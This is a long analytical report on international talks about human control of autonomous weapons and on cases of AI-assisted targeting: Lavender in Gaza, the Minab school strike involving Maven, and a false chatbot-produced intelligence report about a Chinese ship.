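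China objected to naming duration and area, arguing that different battles call for different measures. The objection is surprising because the group had already agreed to similar limits. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that it agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The draft also set no maximum number of hours or square kilometres, so a commander could still have chosen a limit to suit each battle.

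Denmark welcomed the removal of the limit on the number of engagements, and some delegations thought that "scale" already covered it. But a count can interrupt a repeated error that limits on time and area would allow to continue. If a drone carries 20 small bombs and its software mistakes farm trailers for rocket launchers, limits of one hour and ten square kilometres would not stop it from bombing 20 trailers. If it needed new authorisation after every two attacks, a person could notice the error with 18 bombs left. Norway argued for the count on similar grounds, as a practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent.

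Delegations also disagreed about whether the listed measures were compulsory. Pakistan did not want "a menu" from which states could choose, while Israel wanted to introduce the measures with the words "can include, where appropriate". The chair's wording avoided the question. Norway called it "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That ambiguity is also its weakness, because two governments could adopt the wording and disagree about whether they had promised anything.

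The United States said the law of war always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of anticipated effects and measures to limit civilian harm. It also objected that a rule requiring only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects was too weak, because people need to actually limit them. But it did not include the power to intervene after launch among these requirements, because intervention is sometimes not feasible.

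### Whether someone must be able to stop the weapon

Ireland proposed that people who judge an attack lawful must keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the weapon operates. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control. It said such control contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can call off the attack.

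Norway read the Irish wording differently. In its view, if the law requires a new judgment because circumstances have changed, somebody must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that point, but this does not mean that somebody must stand ready to intervene throughout.

The two readings have very different results for different weapons. An interceptor that flies for six seconds is too fast for anyone to learn anything new during the flight, so under Norway's reading its crew could comply by setting limits beforehand and switching the system off between attacks. But suppose a drone searches for two hours, and after half an hour its commander hears that refugees have entered the area. The commander then has to reconsider the attack, and reconsidering is useless if nobody can contact the drone.

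Pakistan identified what was at stake in the choice between requiring care and requiring the capacity to act. A commander who judges carefully before launch complies with a rule that requires only care, even if the weapon cannot be recalled.

The United States acknowledged the concern about long gaps between a human judgment and its effects. It suggested a separate measure to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, again to the extent feasible. That qualification would accommodate air defence, but feasibility depends partly on design, and a manufacturer that leaves out a radio makes recall infeasible. The qualification would be safer if designers had to show that a radio link was impractical before omitting it.

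### What the group adopted

On 3 September, with a day and a half of talks left, the chair issued a revised draft. He had removed a paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, and "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal, and Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing and other issues, according to the United Nations transcript of that session.

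A few days later, the chair presented the adopted report to delegates in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, specifies how people exercise that control, and lists relevant measures. Putting "control" before "human judgment" was a concession. Earlier drafts had "human judgment and control", which Israel thought would lead readers to assume continuous supervision. Sri Lanka and Pakistan feared that the new order would allow control to be treated as something technical that a machine could exercise over itself.

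Governments therefore agreed on the principle and that measures exist to carry it out, but not on how much the principle requires. Just before adoption, Türkiye put on record that references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It also read the provision on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions within limits a human had authorised earlier.

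States also disagreed about how well people must understand the weapons. Earlier wording called for systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to another United Nations transcript, Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", and Britain said that "traceable" is a technical term with no distinct legal meaning. By the chair's account, the adopted text requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

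Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch also wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### The Red Cross's case for binding limits

The ICRC told the group that the law of war requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It does not ask for a human to steer every weapon. It considers the measures in the draft a minimum that already reflects how armed forces use autonomous weapons.

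In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for two rules that the draft lacked. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people or are triggered by their presence. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and that criminals and armed groups would acquire them.

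The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use, and can quickly lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but returns to civilian service before the strike. A tank that was a lawful target at launch will nearly always still be one an hour later, so a judgment made in advance stays valid much longer for a tank than for a bus.

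This restriction deals well with changing circumstances but does little to prevent misidentification. It would not have prevented the Patriot shootdowns, because missiles are military by nature and the batteries mistook aircraft for missiles. It would also stop an army whose enemy travels in ordinary pickup trucks from sending an autonomous weapon to find those trucks, although an operator could still select each one.

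### The case that existing law is enough

Opponents of new rules accept that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. Israel considers the existing law sufficient and sees human control as one way to comply with it, not as a separate requirement. On this view, the law requires attacks to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm, but does not prescribe how. Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of war's harm, and wants each state to choose its own methods of control.

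The United States has also objected to the vocabulary. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it said in 2025 that governments interpret phrases such as "meaningful human control" differently, so combining judgment and control in a single standard would leave more room for disagreement. It preferred to spell out what existing law requires and which measures help carry it out. The dispute over Ireland's proposal, in which Norway and Singapore read the same phrase in opposite ways, lends some support to the US objection.

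Some opponents also fear that a fixed control requirement would outlaw weapons that save lives. In Singapore's example, a treaty that demanded human approval for every shot might force a warship to give up its only defence against a fast missile. This is a good argument against continuous control but not against preset limits. The draft said that constant direct control was not necessary, and a ship's missile defence can easily operate within a limited sector and period. It would also satisfy both of the ICRC's proposed rules, because it targets missiles, which have nobody aboard.

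Existing law is not detailed enough for an outsider to check compliance. Two governments could field the same drone, one with a search limit of 30 minutes and the other with a limit of three days, and both could say in good faith that they comply. A treaty with general limits would not settle which government was right, but it would require both to set a search limit and justify it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

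At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November, the parties gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument. They did not give the group a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reported that the parties will decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished.

The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law governs autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that a majority favoured a binding agreement, but that countries with the technology were reluctant.

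The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* may overstate firm support, because Jurist describes the same 98 states as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. One determined objection could have blocked an instrument even if 127 states had supported it.

European governments were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a protocol. Britain had asked in September for a new mandate that would preserve the consensus, but had not called for a treaty. France considered the elements a sufficient basis for consensus and stressed that the group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Türkiye opposed any step towards a treaty. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate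 to negotiate binding rules.

The new mandate goes further than the old one, since the experts must now draft an instrument and not only its elements. But leaving the instrument's form open will make the drafting harder. In September the group lost a paragraph because delegations could not choose between "shall" and "should", and that choice will recur in nearly every sentence until they know whether the instrument will be legally binding. Supporters of a treaty may also accept weak wording to keep the United States and Russia in the talks, and then see one of them block a binding protocol in 2028 anyway.

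### The Political Declaration and the Global Commission

In 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which is a political promise rather than a treaty. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It covers military AI in general, including the decision-support software that the Geneva text leaves out.

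Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. States should also have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. These examples closely follow the Pentagon's principle of governability. The declaration sets no deadline for shutting a system down and creates no body to check whether states can shut one down.

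The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an expert body initiated by the Dutch government, published *Responsible by Design* in 2025. The commission wants developers and commanders to build legal and ethical requirements into a system throughout its life, instead of relying on the last person involved before an attack. This resembles the British case for intervening earlier. The commission speaks only for its members, whereas the declaration is a political commitment by governments. A parliament or an ally can press an endorsing government to keep that commitment, but neither text gives them a legal remedy.

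| Text | Who stands behind it | Scope | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva report, 2026 | CCW parties, by consensus | Lethal autonomous weapons | Not a treaty; basis for further drafting |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 governments | Military AI in general | Political promise |
| *Responsible by Design*, 2025 | An expert commission | Military AI in general | Advice |

### American and Chinese statements on human control

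The first version of the Political Declaration, from February 2023, also included a provision that states should keep humans in control of actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The November 2023 version omitted this provision. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the US and Chinese governments each affirmed in their published accounts of the meeting that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

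That is a written commitment, although a political one with no means of verification. It covers only the decision to launch, not the warning systems that inform it. A president with full control over the launch could still act on a false alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983.

The 2026 statements about military AI are less firm. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In China's account, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke describes it, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", a phrase about AI in general. Trump said the two sides agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

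Bessent's version would cover far more than nuclear weapons, potentially every strike that software helps plan. But "involved" is at least as vague as the American standard of appropriate judgment. Unless the two governments write down which decisions the agreement covers and what the person has to do, neither can tell whether the other is keeping it.

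## Lavender in Gaza: human approval of machine-generated targets

In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 that people had approved every target in Gaza but decided very little. By their account, software called Lavender listed tens of thousands of people as suspected militants, and in the first weeks of the war an officer might spend only about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this, saying that Lavender is a database for analysts and that every target requires an independent examination.

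### How Lavender scored people

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reports that in earlier wars, senior commanders were the only people Israel bombed in their homes. Officers manually cross-checked the evidence of each commander's rank and found out where he lived and when he was home. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army decided to target every member of Hamas's armed wing for bombing at home, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it did not know who they were.

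The government also wanted more strikes than the old procedure could supply targets for. Two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel (2026) reports this exchange in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, citing the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth.

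Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The officers told Abraham that it gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers had trained it on data about known militants, and people whose data resembled theirs scored highly. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book lists sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often among the things that could raise a score.

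Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. Four of the six officers said the list peaked at about 37,000 names, most of them supposedly junior militants. The number changed whenever someone moved the threshold.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then authorised officers to adopt its lists wholesale. The sample was large enough to estimate an average. If it contained 300 names, the margin of error would be

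1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.034

or about three percentage points either way. But an average does not identify the wrong names. If 10% of a list of 37,000 were errors, 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and the sample gave officers no means of telling which ones.

The 10% error rate also applied only at the threshold the staff had tested. B., a senior officer, said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. Suppose 10,000 people score above the usual threshold and 1,000 of them are not militants. If lowering the threshold adds 5,000 people, 2,000 of whom are not militants, the error rate doubles to 20% and the number of people wrongly listed triples to 3,000.

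Even the definition of an error was loose. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the staff who checked the sample also counted such workers as operatives, they will have missed some of Lavender's mistakes.

### The 20-second check

Officers did not have to check why Lavender had listed someone or examine the raw intelligence behind the score. For supposed junior militants, the sources said, the only remaining check was whether the target was a man. The armed wings have no women, so a woman's voice on the phone meant that the software had probably made a mistake. If the voice was male, B. had permission to bomb, subject to an estimate of civilian deaths. He told Abraham that he contributed "zero added value as a human" beyond stamping the software's choices, and that he spent 20 seconds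 on each target and handled dozens a day.

Listening for a male voice could catch a mistake only when the person using the phone was female, such as a militant's wife. B. said most of Lavender's errors arose because a militant had given his phone to someone else, such as a son, an older brother or a stranger. The check would miss these errors whenever the new owner was male. It would also fail to exclude a male police officer, a militant's male cousin, or a man who shared a militant's name and nickname. An officer who read the messages might have noticed that the phone had changed hands, but the procedure did not require reading them.

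Some of the officers defended the method. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort judgment, but that supports using the software alongside a careful human check, not in place of one. Another officer argued that war leaves no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army had to accept some mistakes. A Patriot crew had a better claim to be short of time, because a missile was minutes away. A low-ranking militant asleep at home is rarely as urgent a target. In Gaza the army set the pace itself, and B. described superiors shouting for more targets.

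### From a name to a bombed house

Once officers approved a name, they could enter it into tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when the person entered his family home. The sources said the army preferred to strike there because people were easiest to find at home. One officer said he added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

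For junior targets the army generally used unguided bombs, which were cheaper and could bring down the whole house. Sources said it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each one, although B. said the limit fell to five for a time. In earlier wars, intelligence staff had spent a long time checking who was in a house. Now, the officers told Abraham, software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as

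10 × 0.5 = 5

Such an estimate can give the correct total for a street but the wrong number for every house. If ten houses each held ten people and half the residents fled, the software would estimate five people in every house, which is within even the strictest limit. But if the 50 who stayed are sheltering in two of the houses, with 25 in each, both houses exceed the highest limit the officers reported. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

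The target was sometimes absent. One officer described a man whom the system placed at home at eight in the evening. By the time the air force bombed the house at three in the morning, he had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were in the building. Three of the sources said they knew of a strike on a family home that missed its target because nobody had checked his location again. If Lavender had identified the wrong man, a second location check would not have helped, because that man would have been at home with his family.

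The officers said that in earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. They said the army dropped this step for junior targets to save time. If so, it lost the chance to learn how often Lavender was wrong in use, rather than in a sample.

The sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes. They cited American pressure, a wish to save munitions, and the fact that most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed.

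### The Israeli military's account

The IDF describes a slower procedure involving more people. In its fullest public statement, which it updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that a trained and authorised analyst must identify every target and check that it meets the legal definition, and that an authorised intelligence officer must then approve it. An operational commander decides whether to strike after hearing from other professionals. The IDF says its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for every attack, and do not permit approval by category.

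In this account, Lavender organises and cross-references intelligence analysts already gathered about members of armed groups. Its entries are not a list of people the army may attack, and an analyst cannot rely on an entry alone. A second tool, Habsora ("the Gospel"), suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to investigate. The IDF argues that such tools reduce errors by showing analysts more of the relevant evidence. It says that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and tries to hide among civilians. Abraham's sources agreed to some extent that Hamas operates from civilian areas.

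In April 2024, the IDF also told the Guardian that it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided and that it had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It added that commanders must judge proportionality on what they know before a strike, not on its results. That is the correct legal test, but it makes the quality of that information more important.

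Much of this describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if superiors suspended the rules or let officers ignore them. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless*, tries to reconcile the two and reports that Israeli academics have defended the process because of the vetting that follows. Later vetting would help only if someone rechecked the target's identity, because a lawyer who weighs ten expected deaths against the value of killing a militant will reach the wrong answer if the man is a civilian.

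Measured against the five conditions for an effective intervention, the two versions look like this:

| Condition | The check the officers described | The procedure the IDF describes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | A voice on a phone | Several intelligence sources |
| Understanding | The average error rate, but not the reason for a score | An entry in the database is never sufficient |
| Time | About 20 seconds | No stated minimum |
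| Authority | Told to treat a listing much like an order | Analyst, intelligence officer and commander each have a role |
| Means of stopping | Withholding approval | Withholding approval at any of three steps |

The officers had a better means of stopping an attack than the Patriot crews, because a strike could not go ahead without their approval, but this was of little use when they had neither the information nor the encouragement to refuse. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) treats Lavender as a case of people relying too much on AI. If the sources are right, the army had told its officers to rely on Lavender, so automation bias is only part of the explanation.

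### Which claims have independent support

The IDF concedes that it uses Lavender. Days after the story broke, IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the system's role in collecting and analysing information about alleged Hamas targets, UPI reported.

The claim that Lavender scores people has support beyond the six officers. Abraham obtained a 2023 lecture in which the colonel who headed Unit 8200's AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, while insisting that people make the decisions. A separate account in the NZ Herald describes Lavender as producing a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement that it does not try to predict who is a terrorist, unless the colonel, who did not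 name Lavender, meant a different tool.

The reported limit on civilian deaths also has some outside support. Common Dreams summarises a New York Times investigation that found that, early in the war, officers could risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike.

The rest, including the 20 seconds, the male-only check, the 90% sample, the list of 37,000 and the strikes on absent targets, depends mainly on anonymous sources. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify them. Anonymity is understandable in people who fear punishment, and six officers with first-hand experience are better evidence than one. But outsiders cannot tell how widespread the practice was, whether it varied between units, or how many people died because of it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens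 its systems, though it suggests the evidence points to a greater interest in speed than in accuracy.

### The film NAZA and the military's replies

More testimony appeared in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, write that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and that in many cases the target of a strike had not been there. They had already used some of the testimony in earlier articles, so not all 24 are new witnesses beyond the original six.

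The IDF rejected the allegations the next day, saying that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or even whether they had served. Two weeks later, i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) reported a military official's claim that targeting has seven stages and that all the witnesses had worked only in the first. These replies are hard to reconcile, because the official must know or infer something about who the witnesses are to place them in a stage. The second reply is stronger, since intelligence staff may well not know how a commander weighed a strike. But if the first stage is identifying targets, they would know how much checking a name received, which is the main point in dispute about Lavender.

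The IDF issued a longer rebuttal on 1 October. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the IDF denied letting AI select targets or ignoring the outcomes of strikes. The second denial contradicts the officers who said that nobody checked after strikes on junior militants. The IDF could support its version without revealing any individual case by publishing how many such checks it made and what share of Lavender's names its analysts rejected.

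Criminal investigations have not settled the matter either. In August 2026 the IDF announced its first criminal investigations into the conduct of troops in Gaza, according to AP's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (2026). The IDF had reviewed 150 incidents and reached decisions on five, all involving other events, such as the killing of 15 Palestinian paramedics.

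### Why rules for weapons may not cover a recommendation

Even in the officers' account, Lavender produced a name, a person approved it, and an aircrew dropped the bomb, so Lavender is not a weapon. The Geneva description and the Pentagon's directive, which does not bind Israel, are both about weapons. They therefore leave out software that only recommends targets, however briefly a person looks at its output.

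Boulanin and colleagues' warning about rubber-stamping suggests getting round this by treating software as autonomous if its users approve everything. However, while inspectors can test a weapon's capabilities before a war, they can learn how carefully people use a list only by watching them at work. One unit might use the software as a research aid while another uses the same software as an automatic source of targets.

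The law of war applies in either case, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. In an interview titled *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak argue that Lavender violates that law. Human Rights Watch (2024) says more cautiously that four Israeli tools, including Lavender, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations and so risk violations. Existing law has nothing as specific as the testing, operating limits and senior review that some governments require for autonomous weapons. A target list that is wrong one time in ten may never have to undergo such a review, though a missile with the same error rate would struggle to pass it.

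Ben Daniel also points out that the law examines attacks one at a time. Each strike might look defensible while thousands of them together kill enormous numbers of people. Requiring a human to approve every strike would not address this, because officers were already approving every one.

Armed forces can object to stricter rules on the grounds that they have always kept lists of suspects, and that a broad definition of decision-support software would include maps, spreadsheets and search engines. The IDF's description of Lavender as a database shows how easily an owner could dispute that its software meets the definition. A rule would work better if it were based on the software's use and covered any program whose output can put a person on a target list. It could require a new accuracy test whenever someone lowers the threshold, and require reviewers to record what they consulted besides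 the software. Britain's JSP 936 comes closest to such a rule, but it only recommends a second source of information.

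## The 2026 Iran war: the Minab school strike and the Chinese ship report

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. That spring, American forces also prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with an AI chatbot. Officials discovered the error when aircraft were already in the air. In both cases, as with Lavender's targets in Gaza, people had the authority to refuse the operation. But each error had entered at an earlier stage and looked like an established fact by the time anyone had to approve the operation.

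### What Maven does and what it leaves to people

American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command-and-control program, to help run the opening strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. The present system, which Keating says is nicknamed the Pentagon's "everything app", combines satellite images, drone feeds and intelligence records on a shared map. It can recommend targets, and staff can use it to follow a target from detection to the choice of a weapon.

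Maven performs much of the "find" and "fix" steps of targeting and supports the later ones, but it does not launch weapons. People still have to verify the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians, approve the strike and order a unit to fire. Maven is therefore a decision-support system and falls outside Directive 3000.09.

An officer who approves a recommendation without opening the underlying intelligence is relying on Maven and whoever compiled its records for verification.

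Speed is the system's main attraction. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reported that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and enabled American forces to hit more than 1,000 targets. On average, that is one target every

86,400 seconds / 1,000 = 86 seconds

Reviewers may have had more than 86 seconds for each target, since many teams can work at once and planners can prepare a list before a war. The United States also knew when it would attack. If a careful check of one fixed site takes four hours, 50 analysts working eight-hour days could check 1,000 sites in ten days. The number of fixed sites they can check depends on how many analysts there are and how early they receive the list.

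A long list also needs to be extremely accurate. Suppose each entry has a 99.9% chance of being correct and the errors are independent. The chance that a list of 1,000 contains at least one wrong target is

1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%

### The strike on the school

The missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a United Nations mission put the toll at 157.

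The reported cause was outdated data. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that U.S. Central Command had created the coordinates from information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence service. Military Times reported that nobody had updated that information to show the school. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military also missed a note saying that one of its targets was a school. If so, it already had information that should have stopped the strike.

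Nobody was likely to notice the mistake at launch, because a Tomahawk cruise missile flies to coordinates set in advance and the sailors who fire it do not see the target. They can redirect newer versions in flight, but they would not do so unless someone gave them a reason.

The public still does not know who reviewed the target. Military Times reported in March that the central question for the inquiries was whether a human had verified the target's accuracy, and that there was no official explanation yet. In October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a human had made the final decision, but he gave no evidence from the inquiry. Even if he is right, that person may not have checked what was at the site.

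Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in Minab. A missile sent to chosen coordinates fits the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, but that does not protect a school if the coordinates are the school's.

Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its first years, blames the command more than the software. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades while the armed forces concentrated on counterterrorism, and that already in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A force short of targeting analysts has a strong incentive to buy software that does their job, but few experienced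 people to notice when the software is wrong.

### What inquiries have established about AI's part

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters, especially from a Bloomberg investigation in September that cited people involved in the internal review.

| Question | Published by an official body | Reported by the press | Still unknown |
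|---|---|---|---|
| How many people died | 157, according to the UN mission | 150 to 175, including at least 123 children | An agreed total |
| Whether the strike was lawful | The UN mission found grounds to believe it was a war crime | | The Pentagon's legal assessment |
| Why the school was on the list | Nothing | Flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI | How much each factor contributed |
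| What Maven did | Nothing | Maven recommended the site as a target | Whether it picked the site out itself or passed on an old entry |
| Who checked the target | Nothing | Petraeus's belief that a human made the final decision | The reviewer, the time spent and the evidence consulted |

Erfan's headline claim that the Pentagon blames AI is overstated. In the findings Bloomberg described, overreliance on AI is one of four contributing factors, and the Pentagon has not publicly endorsed any of them. According to Erfan, President Trump blamed Iran for the strike long before the investigation was finished.

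Maven could have contributed in several ways. Its image recognition might have classified the school as a military building, which would be an error by the AI itself. It might have put an old Defense Intelligence Agency entry on a new list with a high priority. Or staff might have already chosen the site and used Maven only to assign a weapon and a time. Together, the reports of outdated data and Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site fit the second possibility best, but they do not prove it.

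The American military has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 its bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new address. Maven's defenders could argue that the military would also have struck the school if it had used a paper list based on the same entry. The argument against Maven is that it took over work that used to take human analysts hours, according to Erfan's summary, and the analysts might have used some of that time to compare the entry with a recent photograph.

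The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that American forces also used AI tools from Anthropic to attack Iran, within hours of Trump's announcement that the government would stop using them. Their use in the campaign is not evidence that they had any part in choosing the school.

### Changes to Maven after the strike

Keating, citing Bloomberg's September reporting, writes that Palantir responded to the strike by upgrading Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The American military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike.

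The upgrade puts a check where the error seems to have entered, which is what the case for earlier intervention recommends. How much it helps depends on what Maven compares the intelligence with. Suppose 1% of 1,000 targets have outdated entries, and two successive checks each miss one bad entry in ten. If the checks use separate evidence, the expected number of wrong targets that get through both is

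1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1

But if both checks use the same outdated database, the second repeats the mistake of the first. In the worst case, all ten wrong targets remain on the list.

Even without new evidence, software could use dates to flag every site that nobody has photographed for a year, for example, and it would apply the same check to the 700th site as to the first. What happens after the flag matters more. If Maven withholds the target until someone supplies a recent image, there is no strike when nobody acts, whereas if it only shows a warning that an officer can dismiss, the strike still goes ahead by default. Neither Palantir nor Central Command has said publicly whether the new version withholds targets or only warns.

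An automatic recheck may also make the reviewing officers less careful, because they know the software has already checked the entries. Central Command could test for this by slipping a few known bad entries into a training list and counting how many they reject with and without the recheck.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into early American experiments with military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm to civilians and reported that harm increased when it was introduced. AI may not have caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed. But the finding counts against any claim that such tools have already been shown to protect civilians.

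The Pentagon office that might have asked for this evidence was short of staff. It has been responsible for overseeing the responsible use of AI since 2022. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, when the war began, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Seven more officials would probably not have examined the Minab target themselves, but they could have worked on rules for how old a target entry may be and on checking whether commands followed them.

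### The false report about a Chinese ship

During the war, in the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) made this public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on unnamed sources, and some details have more sources than others.

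The fullest summary is in Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026). The sequence was as follows:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The underlying information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
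3. The analyst used AI a second time to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report went out to military officials, and forces moved to intercept the ship. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already airborne.
5. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and discovered both the error and the use of AI.

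One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second claim is a judgment nobody can test, because it depends on how China would have responded to an armed boarding, which could have ended with an apology or with shots. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official thought the type of chatbot made little difference, because the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

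The third step probably did as much damage as the second. A colleague who saw the claim on a chatbot's screen might have asked how reliable it was. Once AI had put the claim into the usual format, readers had no obvious reason to treat it differently from a report by an experienced analyst who had spent a week on the documents. The format led them to expect checks that, as far as is known, nobody had done.

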